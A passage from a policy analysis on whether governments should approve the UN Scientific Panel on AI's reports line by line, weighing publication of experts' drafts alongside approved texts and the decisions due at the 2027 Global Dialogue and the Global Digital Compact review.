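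Governments that could not agree on a joint response might still respond separately. Separate responses would give readers more detail than a joint statement, but they would favour countries with enough specialists to write their own. Small states could respond as a group.

### Publishing the experts' draft

A panel that kept line-by-line approval could publish the experts' draft on the same day as the approved text, with the changes marked. The IPCC releases drafts and review comments later, after the news coverage has passed, when mostly researchers look at them. In the model, readers would see both the draft's 8 and the approved 6, and they would still see the 8 if governments deleted the sentence.

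This might make authors more candid. They would have less reason to soften a finding in advance, because governments could no longer keep the stronger version from readers, and less reason to exaggerate it for bargaining, because other experts could check the draft.

But publishing the draft alongside the approved version might make some authors more cautious. Governments can more easily forgive a strong draft they saw in confidence than one journalists can quote against them. Authors who worried about the panel's funding or mandate might therefore soften the text before anyone saw it, and comparing the two published versions would not reveal that.

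The effect of publishing the draft on governments is also uncertain. At the chemicals panel's first plenary, two delegations preferred secret ballots because open voting might limit some delegations' freedom to express their preferences, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 February 2026* (2026). Publishing the draft could limit delegates in a similar way. A delegate who expected to answer for a deletion in the press might not ask for it, which would protect the findings. But a delegate might also refuse a reasonable compromise because people at home could see what the government had given up. Marking the changes without naming the countries that asked for them would reduce this pressure, but it would also do less to deter delegates from asking for deletions.

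Readers would need some explanation of the changes, because many would correct errors or make a sentence clearer. The 2014 session on the impacts of climate change produced 288 revisions. Authors could label each of that many revisions as a correction, a clarification or a government request, but probably not on the last night of a session.

If a panel published both texts, people would quote whichever suited them. They already do this with approved summaries and unapproved chapters, and the International Court of Justice had no difficulty using both.

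### Decisions due in 2027

The UN will have a chance to try something like paired documents in May 2027. The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The UN AI Panel must present its annual report at the same meeting.

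In May 2025, the resolution's negotiators were considering a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The July draft still called for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The adopted resolution replaced the negotiations with consultations and the declaration with common understandings.

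The UN General Assembly told the co-chairs to take account of summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but that instruction does not mention the Panel's reports. The Center on International Cooperation urges the co-chairs to use the Panel's work to guide the consultations. If the co-chairs did so, the common understandings would partly show which findings governments were willing to repeat. But like the AI summit declarations, they would be weak evidence of what an approval session would do to the findings.

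The common understandings will inform the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the "continuation" of the Panel's terms of reference. This wording does not require a decision or clearly provide for a redesign of the Panel, although the Assembly could presumably redesign it with a new resolution.

Governments that wanted more influence could revive the "Plenary on AI" proposed in the May 2025 draft. This body of member states would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. CADE's account does not mention a power to approve reports. The plenary would let governments advise the experts regularly, but it would also give those that wanted a veto a forum in which to ask for one later.

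The General Assembly can decide by vote, so it could introduce a veto even if some governments objected. If the change needed only a simple majority and as many states voted as in February 2026, 60 votes would be enough. It could presumably also vote to remove the veto later, unless it had made the Panel a separate body whose members could change the rules only by consensus, as on the chemicals panel.

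The Panel can involve governments more before the review. It could invite their written comments on its next draft and publish them with its replies, or let governments submit short dissenting notes. Either step would take some time, but it would give governments that feel excluded an alternative before they decide whether to ask for a veto.
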